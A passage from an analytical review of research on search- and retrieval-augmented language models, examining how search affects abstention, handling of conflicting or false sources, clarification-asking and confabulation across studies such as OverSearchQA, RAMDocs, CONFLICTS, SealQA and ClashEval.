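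Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Abstention accuracy, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper describes these changes as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, but those are relative changes. In percentage points, they are 13.3 and 7.0. (The nine printed results without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%, so the fall is closer to six points.)

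Much of this fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without search, it had answered only 35.0% of the answerable questions correctly, far fewer than most of the other models, so its high abstention may have reflected a general tendency not to answer. The table gives average abstention accuracy with and without Hermes.

| Questions | Nine models: no search → search | Eight models, without Hermes: no search → search |
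|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 27.7 → 22.0 | 27.1 → 23.2 |
| False premise | 69.6 → 60.7 | 67.8 → 64.1 |
| No known answer | 65.0 → 60.4 | 63.1 → 63.5 |
| All three | 54.7 → 47.7 | 52.7 → 50.2 |

Without Hermes, the overall fall is about 2.5 points, or roughly 15 of the 594 questions per model. Seven of the eight models abstained less with search, and Kimi K2 abstained slightly more. On questions with no known answer, the average hardly changed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

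A difference of 2.5 points could partly come from the grading. When a person checked 100 of GPT-4o-mini's replies to unanswerable questions, the automatic grader's label matched the person's on 84. The grader is also instructed not to count a reply that involves search as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty but continues to search or answer. A similarly hedged reply from a model without search might count as one. The comparison with Wikipedia search is therefore only weak evidence that search itself reduces abstention.

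The evidence from live web search is stronger, and web search is also closer to what people use in products. Xie and colleagues repeated the test with web search for six of the models, excluding Hermes. The six had an average abstention accuracy of 52.5% without search, 50.2% with Wikipedia and 46.5% with the web. All six abstained less with web search than without search, by 4.2 to 7.9 points. The extra rule for search replies applied to both Wikipedia and the web, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. Xie and colleagues suggest that the web returns a confusing mixture of signals.

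For the same six models, web search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 59.8% to 72.3%, or about 12 more right answers per 100. It also led to six fewer abstentions per 100 unanswerable questions. If a right answer and an abstention count equally, search helps overall unless unanswerable questions are about twice as common as answerable ones. But a missed abstention might matter much more to a user asking about a dog's prednisone dose.

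### What the failures look like

Without search, the eight models other than Hermes failed to flag almost three in four underspecified questions. Search made this somewhat worse, but most of the failures would have occurred without it.

One case shows how search can lead a model towards a single reading of a question. Without search, Llama 3.2 3B answered "Who was playing when the shooting started?" by saying that there had been many shootings and asking which one the user meant. After one search, it described the 2004 shooting at a nightclub in Columbus, Ohio, where the band Damageplan was on stage. A grader looking for abstention would fail this answer, but it isn't clearly a confabulation, because the model named the event and a user with a different shooting in mind would notice.

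Other failures are harder to excuse. When asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi K2 without search said that there is no scientifically verified location. After one search, it gave coordinates in Mauritania and called the site the most promising candidate. When asked for two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini without search said that dragons are mythical. With search, it named two kinds of lizard that eat small rodents. The information about the lizards may well be accurate, but it doesn't show that a cotton rat can eat them. Xie and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each type of failure is.

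Some grading decisions are debatable too. When asked "We has been at war for how many years?", GPT-4o-mini used search and listed four current conflicts, with start dates for some of them. Xie and colleagues present this as a failure to ask for clarification, although they instructed their grader to accept a reply that covers several perspectives.

### Search limits, reasoning and conversation history

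Models given a search tool don't always use it. Across six models, Xie and colleagues counted an average of 0.62 searches per question among the questions the models handled correctly, so at least 38% of these questions involved no search. The main comparison therefore measures the effect of offering search, and the effect of reading retrieved text could be larger. When the researchers cut the searches short, they found that an average of 0.36 searches per question would have been enough to produce the same correct responses.

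They also varied the maximum number of searches for OpenAI's o4-mini, using the model's own search tool. As the limit rose from zero to 19, abstention accuracy fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at a limit of around seven. The average of the two measures was 57.4% without search, 59.9% with a limit of one, 60.9% with three and 60.1% with 19, by which point the cost per correct response had risen more than twelvefold.

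Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high barely changed its abstention accuracy, which fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, or about seven questions. This drop is too small to prove much on its own. Xie and colleagues relate it to AbstentionBench, in which Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining, even without tools. Xie and colleagues also compared GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini, and found that answer accuracy rose and abstention fell with each more elaborate system. These systems differ in more than the amount of reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

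Earlier questions in a conversation also affected how often the model abstained. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini the same final question after different histories, in conversations of up to nine turns. After a series of answerable questions, the model was less likely to abstain on an unanswerable one. A mixed history also reduced abstention, but less. After only unanswerable questions, abstention stayed about the same or rose slightly. A test that asks each question in a fresh conversation might therefore overestimate how often a model abstains in ordinary use. The experiment covered only one model, so it's unclear how general the effect is.

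### What the search returned

Poor search results did not always reduce abstention. The six models averaged 50.2% with the recent copy of Wikipedia, 47.9% with a copy from 2018, and 50.1% with a noisy collection of web text that excluded Wikipedia. However, the noisy text led to many more searches and made each correct response about 3.6 times as expensive. Models may more easily identify a question as unanswerable when nothing they retrieve looks useful.

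Xie and colleagues then used another language model to mark whether each retrieved document signalled that the question was unanswerable, for example by mentioning uncertainty or a mistaken premise. The models abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when none of the documents did so, and on 89% to 99% when all of them did. In between, abstention generally rose with the share of such documents.

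The paper calls the remaining documents "positive" and describes them as supporting an answer. But the marking instructions cover only whether a document signals that the question is unanswerable, so the positive group also includes irrelevant documents. The low abstention in this group might result from misleading evidence, off-topic text, or both.

The large gap also does not show that the documents caused the abstentions, because the question affects both what the search returns and whether the model abstains. Most models can easily tell that a question about who will be president in 2075 is unanswerable, and a search for it is likely to return pages about an unknown future. "Who was playing when the shooting started?" looks like an ordinary question, and a search returns accounts of particular shootings. Models might abstain more on the 2075 question even if they received the same documents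 for both.

The models also wrote their own search queries. A model already inclined to reject a false premise could search for "are dragons real?" and retrieve pages stating that they are not. In that case, the retrieved documents would be a result of the model's inclination rather than its cause. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the question fixed and replace only the documents.

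The study's closest thing to such a test had a much smaller effect. Xie and colleagues generated ten short documents explaining why the information was unavailable and added them to the searchable collection for every question, including the answerable ones. Abstention accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.8%, and answer accuracy fell from 71.4% to 70.9%. The new documents may have ranked too low for the search to return them, so this result doesn't rule out a large causal effect. It does show that adding warnings isn't enough when the search may never find them. Documents that signal unanswerability are normally rare, and made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions.

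### Prompts and separate checks

Simple changes to the instructions worked better than adding documents. One prompt told the models that a question might be unanswerable and that they could say "I don't know". Another added five worked examples. A third approach asked the models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to answer it. The results are averages for the same six models with Wikipedia search.

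| Remedy | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Permission to abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Permission and worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Answerability check first | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Added documents | 70.9% | 53.8% |

The three changes to the instructions raised abstention by an average of 11.5 points, while answer accuracy fell by less than two points. The gain in abstention is larger than the average loss from search, even web search, so prompt wording can affect abstention more than access to a search tool does. But the study did not give the same prompts to the models without search, so it can't show whether a well-prompted unaided model would still abstain more than one with search.

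The worked examples may also inflate the results. One is a question about who will be president of the United States in 2050, which closely resembles the test's questions about future events. In another, the model is shown that "I don't know" is the right answer when a user asks what the weather is like without giving a place or time. By that example, "I don't know" would be an acceptable reply to the question about Georgia, but a user would learn more from hearing both capitals.

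Joren and colleagues tried a separate filter that decides whether to release the model's answer, based on the model's own confidence and a second model's judgement of whether the text is sufficient. For open models, they measured confidence by sampling 20 answers and asking the model five times whether an answer was correct. That would cost too much for commercial models, so they asked those for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combined the confidence score with the sufficiency label to predict errors. The system abstained when its score fell below a chosen threshold.

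Raising the threshold reduces coverage (the share of questions the system answers) but should increase selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are right). At many levels of coverage, adding the sufficiency label improved selective accuracy over confidence alone, with reported gains of 2% to 10%. On HotpotQA, Gemma gained more than 10% when it answered only the questions where it was most reliable, and Gemini gained more than 5% at around 70% coverage. Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue, where it got few answers right and the regression gave the label no weight.

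The filter is particularly weak when evidence is ambiguous or conflicting. To save computing time, it uses a smaller rater that processes the text in separate chunks and labels the whole text sufficient if any one chunk is. Two conflicting histories of Tbilisi could fall into different chunks, and each would pass on its own. A rater given all the text at once might detect the conflict.

Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a commercial system in which one component checks whether the retrieved passages and a draft answer are sufficient. If they aren't, it lists what is missing and requests another search. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the system searches for "rashes" and finds the missing information.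 The system answered 90.1% of questions correctly on a test that required it to choose among four document collections.

Those questions all had known answers, so the result is little evidence of how the system handles records that never mention an allergy. With such records, the system needs to stop searching and say that the answer is missing, but o4-mini became less likely to abstain as its search limit rose. A sufficiency check might prevent that, but testing this would require questions that remain unanswerable after every search.

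### Training models to abstain

Joren and colleagues also tried to train Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to abstain. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 questions with retrieved text. In one version, every training answer came from the answer key. In two others, they replaced 20% of the answers with "I don't know", choosing them at random in one and only from questions with insufficient text in the other.

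Every fine-tuned version abstained less than the original model did with retrieval. For Llama on MuSiQue, abstention fell from 53.6% to 31.4–38.8%, and wrong answers rose from 26.8% to 36.0–39.4%. Including "I don't know" in the training data helped only compared with training on answers alone. Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) conclude in conference slides, also titled *Sufficient Context*, that fine-tuning "does not really work".

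The training data may explain this. On HotpotQA, the text was insufficient for about 56% of the questions, but the researchers replaced at most 20% of the answers. More than a third of the examples therefore still trained the model to give a definite answer that the text did not support. A better test would replace the answer wherever neither the text nor the model's own knowledge was enough.

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, take this approach. They sort the training questions by whether the model can answer them unaided and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. If the model can answer unaided or the passages contain the answer, the training favours the right answer over "I don't know". Otherwise, it favours "I don't know" even over the right answer, because the model could only have guessed it.

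The method also gives more weight to examples where memory and retrieval disagree. Two added components estimate whether the evidence supports an answer, one from the question alone and the other from the question with its passages. Each divides a total of 1 between "supported" (S), "unsupported" (U) and "uncertain". The conflict score is

κ = m₁(S) × m₂(U) + m₁(U) × m₂(S)

where m₁ is the estimate without passages and m₂ the estimate with them. Suppose that m₁ assigns 0.7 to supported, 0.1 to unsupported and 0.2 to uncertain, while m₂ assigns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The conflict score is then 0.56 + 0.01, or 0.57. The training weight is 1 + γκ(1 − u), where u is the uncertainty with passages and γ controls the strength of the adjustment. With γ set to 1, this example gets a weight of about 1.51. If the estimate with passages is very uncertain, the weight stays close to 1, so that vague passages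 don't dominate the training.

The results depend on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, ERA abstained on 75.9% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 59.6% for an earlier training method, Divide-Then-Align. It also answered more of the answerable questions correctly, 53.7% against 49.0%. But only about half of its abstentions were on questions it could not have answered. On Qwen3-8B, ERA abstained on 40.8% of the unanswerable questions, fewer than Divide-Then-Align's 47.6%. It still scored better overall on that model because it answered more of the answerable questions correctly, 62.2% against 43.6%.

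Shin and colleagues did not include an unaided model in this comparison, so their results show that training can change abstention in a retrieval-grounded system, but not whether the trained system confabulates less than it would without retrieval. They also define an unanswerable question more narrowly than OverSearchQA does, as one whose answer is missing from both the model and the passages. If a model can already give both capitals, this training would not teach it that the question about Georgia needs two answers.

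## Experiments with sources that give different answers

Retrieved documents can give different answers because they are about different things or because some of them are wrong. Pages on the country of Georgia and the US state correctly give different capitals, but two histories that give different years for the founding of Tbilisi can't both be right. Documents aren't labelled with the kind of disagreement, so the system also has to work out which kind it is.

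### Several right answers and some false ones

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test dataset that mixes the two cases. It has 500 questions about names that several people or things share, such as "In which year was Michael Jordan born?" The answer is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a computer scientist of the same name. The questions come from an earlier dataset, AmbigDocs, and each has one to three correct answers, averaging 2.2.

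For each correct answer, the researchers searched the web and kept one to three short passages that contained it, so one valid answer can have three supporting passages while another has only one. They added up to two false passages and up to two that were irrelevant or of poor quality. To make a false passage, they took a real one and replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, so a biography of the basketball player might give 1998 instead. Questions have an average of 5.5 passages, of which 3.8 support a valid answer, 0.6 are false and 1.1 are irrelevant.

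A reply passes only if it includes every correct answer and no false ones. If the correct answers are 1963 and 1956, a reply that gives only 1963 fails, and so does one that adds 1998.

Wang and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on RAMDocs and on 1,000 questions from AmbigDocs, where the passages differ because the names are ambiguous. They also used 1,000 questions from FaithEval, where the passages contradict each other and only one answer is right. Each cell shows the percentage of replies that passed, first for the unaided model and then for that model with all the passages in its prompt.

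| Model | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 → 51.5 | 2.5 → 25.0 | 31.0 → 21.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3 → 54.2 | 5.8 → 32.6 | 26.7 → 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8 → 41.2 | 4.2 → 20.6 | 26.4 → 38.5 |

Retrieval raised every score on the two ambiguous sets. On the contradictory passages, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score, barely changed Llama's and raised Qwen's. GPT-4o-mini probably answered only a sample of the questions, since 2.5% of 500 is 12.5, which is not a whole number of questions. A sample of 200 per dataset would fit all its scores, and its drop on FaithEval would then be 20 questions.

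### Why the unaided scores are so low

An unaided model that answers "1963" to the Jordan question fails, just as it would with a made-up year or "I don't know", even though 1963 is a valid answer. Wang and colleagues observe that models without documents tend to give only one valid answer to an ambiguous question. The rise from 1.0% to 51.5% therefore shows that the passages helped GPT-4o-mini list all the answers, but not that it confabulated less.

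The prompts also differed. With retrieval, the models saw a worked example that went through four passages about Michael Jordan, accepted 1963 and 1956, and explained why 1998 was wrong. They could also reply "unknown". The unaided prompt asked for all the correct answers if there were several, but it gave no example, did not mention "unknown" and told the model to give only the exact answer. These differences may explain some of the gap.

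FaithEval is a fairer comparison because each question has one right answer, which an unaided model can give in full. The unaided model never sees the false passages, so the result shows whether the correct text helps more than the false text harms. For GPT-4o-mini, the harm was greater. But a failed reply isn't necessarily a confabulation, because a reply that gave both answers and said that the sources disagreed would fail for containing a wrong answer.

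Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring false answers separately. When they analyzed their own retrieval method with Llama on RAMDocs, about 69% of the answers it listed were correct, so about 31% were wrong. This error rate is a better indicator of confabulation than the pass rate, but they give no matching figure for the unaided model.

### A debate with one document per agent

That method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone and explains its answer. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and explanations and writes a combined answer with reasons. Each agent then receives the combined answer along with its document, and keeps or changes its own answer. The process ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds, and the user receives the aggregator's last answer.

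In the Jordan example, two agents first answer 1963 and 1956. The aggregator keeps both years because the agents' explanations show that their passages describe different men. A third agent answers 1998, but its passage is about the basketball player, whose birth year another passage gives as 1963, so the aggregator drops 1998. A fourth agent answers "unknown" because its passage covers Jordan's career but doesn't mention his birth.

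The debate beat plain retrieval for every model on every dataset. The gains were large on FaithEval, where Llama, for example, rose from 27.3% to 43.1%. Removing the aggregator lowered the score there by 19 points, and stopping after one round lowered it by about 5. On RAMDocs the gains were between 1.8 and 5.8 points, and the best score was still only 34.4%. The method also takes a lot of compute, with about 20 model calls for an average RAMDocs question if the debate runs for three rounds.

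The procedure separates the two Jordans well because their passages describe different careers. It has less information to use when two passages about the same person disagree. The model may have learned in training that the basketball player was born in 1963, but for an obscure person it might have only the two passages.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of passages supporting each answer. In one experiment, 200 questions had two correct answers, one supported by a single passage and the other by one to three. All the passages were true and relevant. As the imbalance grew, the score for plain retrieval fell by up to 8%, which the researchers attribute to the model leaving out the less supported answer. The debate's score changed less, since each passage has its own agent.

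A second experiment used 200 questions with two correct answers each. Each correct answer had one supporting passage, and the researchers added one to three passages that supported a wrong answer. Plain retrieval's score fell by 46%. The debate's score also fell but stayed higher than plain retrieval's. The two experiments suggest that models treat repetition as evidence, which is reasonable when sources are independent, but websites often copy each other.

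Astute RAG, another method in the study, shows why one remedy may not suit both kinds of disagreement. It prompts the model to write down what it remembers, groups the retrieved and remembered passages that agree, and tries to identify the most reliable group. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the FaithEval score from 21.0% to 34.0% but cut the AmbigDocs score from 51.5% to 15.0%. Choosing one group makes sense when only one answer can be right, but it discards a correct answer when two people share a name, as the two Jordans do.

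### Matching the reply to the kind of disagreement

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system should identify the kind of disagreement between sources before it answers. Its dataset, CONFLICTS, sorts 458 questions into five categories of disagreement and specifies how a system should respond to each.

| Category | Questions | Example | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
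| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer, without needless doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Who has the biggest airport? | Combines the answers, such as one airport by area and another by passengers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Describes the debate and summarises each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Gives the latest figure, and may mention older ones |
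| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Gives the right date and ignores the wrong one |

The question about Georgia's capital would count as complementary information, because one person can accept both answers. The question about Tbilisi's founding would probably count as conflicting opinions, a category that includes cases where historians have no consensus.

The questions come from five older datasets. For most of them, the researchers took the top ten Google results and extracted the most relevant part of each page. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled each question separately, then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They found only five cases of misinformation, perhaps because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. Five is too few for firm conclusions about false sources. The other counts reflect the choice of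 questions, so they don't show how often each kind of disagreement occurs on the web.

Each reply gets up to three scores. Factual grounding is the share of its factual sentences that the search results support. Answer recall applies to the 228 questions with a single right answer and measures whether the reply includes it. Expected behaviour measures whether the reply suits the category, as rated by an LLM judge that agreed with people on 89% of a sample of 100.

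With a plain retrieval prompt, the replies of six model versions were 90% to 98% grounded and included the right answer in 87% to 92% of cases, but only 59% to 68% behaved as expected. One reply about *Prison Break* gave April 4, 2017 as the premiere of season 5 and May 30 as the date "the season was released", with a citation for each. May 30 was the date of the last episode, but a source gave it as the release date, so checking each sentence against its source would miss the error.

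Models had the most trouble with questions on which sources gave conflicting opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the version that reasons before answering, behaved as expected on only 36.2% of them. In a sample of failures, Cattan and colleagues found replies that gave only one side, or gave several but strongly favoured one. Some of these replies are confabulations in the sense used here. If half the retrieved studies find that fasting helps people with diabetes and half find that it doesn't, the evidence as a whole doesn't support a flat "yes", but that answer can still get a perfect grounding score because at least one study supports it.

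When the same model first named the category and then wrote its reply, its score on conflicting opinions rose to 73.3%. That gain accounts for nearly all of its overall improvement, from 68.3% to 76.6%. On questions without a conflict, its score fell from 78.4% to 74.7%. The researchers had already found that some of its failures on such questions involved needless hedging, and a prompt that tells a model to look for conflict could make it hedge more.

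Recognising the category seems to be harder than writing a suitable reply. When the researchers supplied the correct category, all six versions behaved as expected on 88% to 91% of questions. But when they asked models to identify the category, the best model was right 65.3% of the time.

CONFLICTS doesn't test models without search results, so it can't show whether search makes replies to contested questions better or worse. A model might well have learned in training that researchers disagree about fasting and diabetes, and report this without any documents. Search results that favour one side could then make its reply worse, though search could also supply a side the model would otherwise have left out.

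### Scoring disagreement before answering

In *EVIDENTIALRAG*, Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) describe a system that measures how much passages disagree and uses that number to determine what kind of reply to give. A small model scores each passage's evidence for each candidate answer. If there are M candidates and a passage's scores add up to E, the belief in an answer with score e is e/(E + M). The rest, M/(E + M), is uncertainty. An irrelevant passage has scores near zero, so its uncertainty is close to 1.

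The system then combines the passages two at a time. For passages with uncertainties u₁ and u₂, the new uncertainty is

u₁u₂ + λK

where K is the conflict between the passages, found by multiplying the belief in each answer from one passage by the belief in every different answer from the other and adding the results. The setting λ, 0.6 by default, controls how much of the conflict becomes uncertainty. The remaining belief goes to the candidate answers in proportion to their support. If the final uncertainty is below 0.35, the system answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65 it explains that the sources disagree, and from 0.65 it abstains.

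Suppose two histories give different years for the founding of Tbilisi, and each leads to a belief of 0.8 in its own year and an uncertainty of 0.2. Then K is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the combined uncertainty is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64, or about 0.42. The system explains the disagreement, as it should. If both histories gave the same year, K would be zero, the uncertainty would be 0.04, and the system would answer directly.

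One weakness of the formula is that its result can depend on the order in which the system combines the documents. Suppose a third history gives the same year as the first, with the same strength. If the system combines the two conflicting histories first and then adds the third, the uncertainty falls to about 0.22, and the system states the majority year as its answer. If it combines the two matching histories first, the uncertainty ends at about 0.47, and the system explains the disagreement. The formula also gives a copied claim as much weight as an independent one.

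Hossain and colleagues tested the system with Llama 3 models on questions from the retrieval benchmark CRAG whose retrieved text was unreliable or contradictory. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it made any factual claim that the evidence or the reference answer contradicted or failed to support. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming that abstentions contain no such claims.

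| System | Hallucinated | Abstained | Hallucinated, as a share of other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 68.4% | 5.2% | 72% |
| Corrective RAG, which checks retrieval quality | 45.3% | 25.1% | 60% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 39.2% | 57% |

Most of EvidentialRAG's advantage over Corrective RAG in this table comes from abstaining more often. That may be the right choice when sources conflict, but it is not the same as making the remaining answers more reliable. A run with higher thresholds suggests a larger benefit, with 32.1% hallucinated and 28.4% abstained. Oddly, the system hallucinated less in that run even though it abstained less, and the paper doesn't explain why. The experiments didn't include an unaided model, so they don't show whether any of these ways of using retrieval is better than having no documents.

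### Contested questions with and without search

No study found so far has asked one model the same contested question with and without search and checked whether each reply presents the matter as settled. Several datasets could support this comparison. ConflictingQA, as Cattan and colleagues describe it, contains controversial yes-or-no questions and records which side each search result takes. DebateQA pairs debatable questions with several points of view. For WikiContradict, annotators wrote questions about pairs of contradictory Wikipedia passages.

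The closest available test is *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which uses 254 questions that have one right answer but confusing search results. For some questions, a search returns a mix of correct and misleading answers, and for others it returns no correct answer. These are the percentages of questions that five of the tested models answered correctly.

| Model | Without search | With search |
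|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| o3-mini | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 |

Search helped GPT-5 a great deal but halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell most on facts that don't change, from 32.9% to 15.2%, and rose slightly on facts that change within a year, from 6.2% to 7.8%. One would expect this pattern if confusing search results had displaced correct answers from memory.

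However, the models did not all search in the same way. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 used ChatGPT's own search, while for the other three the researchers put Google results into the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 might have done better if it could have run more searches. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, because the researchers tested it after publishing the questions and couldn't rule out that it had found them online.

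As might be expected, search results that contained both right and wrong answers were less harmful than results that contained no right answer. On questions where the results conflicted, o3-mini scored 13.9% with or without search. On questions where they contained no right answer, its score fell from 10.9% without search to 8.2% with it. GPT-4.1 gained from search in both cases, but more when the results conflicted.

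Pham and colleagues' grader separated incorrect replies from unattempted ones, but these accuracy figures combine the two, so DeepSeek-R1's fall could reflect more false answers, more abstentions or both. The questions are also unusually hard because the researchers revised each one until several models repeatedly failed it.

### Search agents that could ask

When a question is ambiguous, a search agent can also ask the user. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents do this. For each of 210 questions, annotators chose a little-known target and a popular alternative, then described only what the two had in common. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns to hit a very fast projectile and opponents try to intercept it. The expected answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport, and the popular alternative is baseball. Only a simulated user has the distinguishing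 details, such as the plastic puck and the fan-shaped field 300 metres long, and it answers the agent's questions with "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

Deng and colleagues tested eight models under several conditions, including one where the model received the hidden details from the start. The averages for the eight models are calculated from the study's results.

| What the model could do | Average accuracy, eight models | GPT-5 |
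|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Search | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Ask the user | 13.8% | 25.2% |
| Search and ask the user | 9.3% | 13.7% |
| Read the hidden details | 61.6% | 67.9% |

The low scores with search are partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They checked by hand that a web search would not settle a question, and rewrote any that two of three strong models could answer without asking. It is more useful to compare the two conditions with a simulated user. Models that could only ask did better on average than models that could also search, and none of the eight scored higher with both tools. This may be because agents with a search tool look through pages that can't clarify what the user means instead of asking. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4 asked a question in only about 11% of its rounds.

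The study also measured confidence, which is closer to confabulation than accuracy is. Each model gave a confidence score with its answer, and the researchers compared these scores with the model's accuracy. Across the eight models, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 83 points without search and 79 with it. Accuracy rose by about the same amount, so the models' stated confidence, which was as high as 87%, must have barely changed, and search did not help them recognize when they were guessing. More than nine in ten of their answers were wrong in both conditions.

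These models eventually had to answer, so the experiment can't show how often they would have abstained, but it does show that some could have done better by asking more questions. On a sample of 50 problems, GPT-5's accuracy reached 40% when the researchers required it to ask the user at least eight questions, compared with at most 20% when it chose how many to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and GPT-4o-mini did not improve. GPT-4o-mini had already asked more than twice as many questions as GPT-5 on a sample of the same size, but it got much less information from the replies.

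More elaborate products did no better on the full set. OpenAI's Deep Research answered 6.7% correctly and ByteDance's Doubao Deep Search 10.0%. The descriptions in these questions are longer and more contrived than most real queries, so the figures don't measure how often the products fail in ordinary use.

### Incomplete answers and unstated assumptions

Agents that search without asking for clarification often give answers that are true but incomplete. For *DEEPAMBIGQA*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 3,600 multi-step questions, half of them with ambiguous names. One question is which films the cast members of *City of God* have directed. Films from 2002 and 2011 share that title, and each leads to a different list. The models could search a copy of Wikipedia as they worked.

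GPT-5 had a precision of 0.91 on the ambiguous questions, meaning that on average 91% of the items it listed were correct. Its recall was 0.48, so it found about half of the correct items. On the unambiguous questions, precision was 0.93 and recall was 0.71. Ambiguity therefore made its answers much less complete but hardly less accurate. In most failures, the missing items were not in the retrieved text. A prompt to expand and clarify the question before searching raised recall on ambiguous questions by 0.13.

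A reply that lists only the films from the 2002 cast contains nothing made up, but unless it mentions the other *City of God*, it implies that the list is complete. Precision and recall don't measure this implied claim. Ji and colleagues also didn't test a model without search, so their results can't show whether search makes such implied claims more or less common.

Ambiguity can also arise during the search. A question about the climate of an author's birthplace looks clear until the agent reads that the author comes from "Georgia", which could be the country or the US state. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tests agents that meet an ambiguity partway through a chain of searches. Its 211 tasks contain 463 such ambiguities. Even the stronger models often failed to notice them or to ask a useful question, and a wrong assumption at one step carried over into later ones.

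Newer agents still make assumptions of this kind. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied three deep research agents, including one that used GPT-5.4. Such agents search many times and write long reports with citations. To find out what people leave out of their questions, the team collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent. In 176 cases, the user's final query included information missing from the first. The first query most often lacked limits such as a time or place (45%), followed by precise terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

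Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions, for instance by replacing "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". The agents' reports met the original need less well, but their citations were about as accurate as before. When the researchers removed everything they could, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them fell by 2.1 percentage points for the GPT-5.4 agent and rose by 0.5 for DR Tulu, a small open model. Neither change was statistically significant. The third agent doesn't cite its sources, so it has no such score.

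The paper concludes that vague questions do not lead to more hallucination, but its measure shows only that the cited documents support the reports about as well as before. Uncited claims and assumptions about what the user meant don't affect the score. The agents often made such assumptions. They struggled to recognise when a query lacked something important, and even when they did, they often went ahead without asking. With less in the query to guide them, they drew more of their search terms from parametric memory. An agent that guesses the wrong drug or decade can then find good sources but answer a question the user didn't ask.

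## Experiments with false documents

A plausible false document can lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it gets right unaided. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) asked a model how many neurons the human brain contains. Without documents, it correctly answered about 86 billion. When given passages that contradicted this figure, it answered 97 billion.

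The second answer is a faithful error, like the hot dog story, rather than a confabulation, because the available evidence supports it. The user still gets a false figure, and a link to the source may make it more convincing. But if another retrieved passage gives 86 billion, stating "97 billion" as settled is a confabulation.

False passages can still count as sufficient context. In the formula for when retrieval helps, they therefore raise *a*, the wrong-answer rate on questions where the search appears to have succeeded.

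### ClashEval

*How faithful are RAG models?* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) reports an early large test. GPT-4 wrote the 1,294 questions from web pages about drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and from Wikipedia articles that gave years, names and cities. A later version of the paper calls the question set ClashEval. The first version reports that GPT-4 gave the source page's answer to 34.7% of the questions without any document, and to 94% with the original excerpt.

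The researchers then changed the answer in the excerpt. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They also created slight, fictitious and absurd variants of names, so Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. The later version tests six models and reports separately the cases where the model's unaided answer was right and the document was wrong. GPT-4o replaced its correct answer with the altered one in 60.8% of these cases, and Claude Opus did so in 31.3%.

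Models followed the document less often when they were confident in their own answer, or when the altered value was far from that answer. For example, GPT-4 put the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation at 20 mg, though the reference value is 30 mg. It kept its answer when the document listed 3 mg or 300 mg, but adopted the document's value when it was 45 mg.

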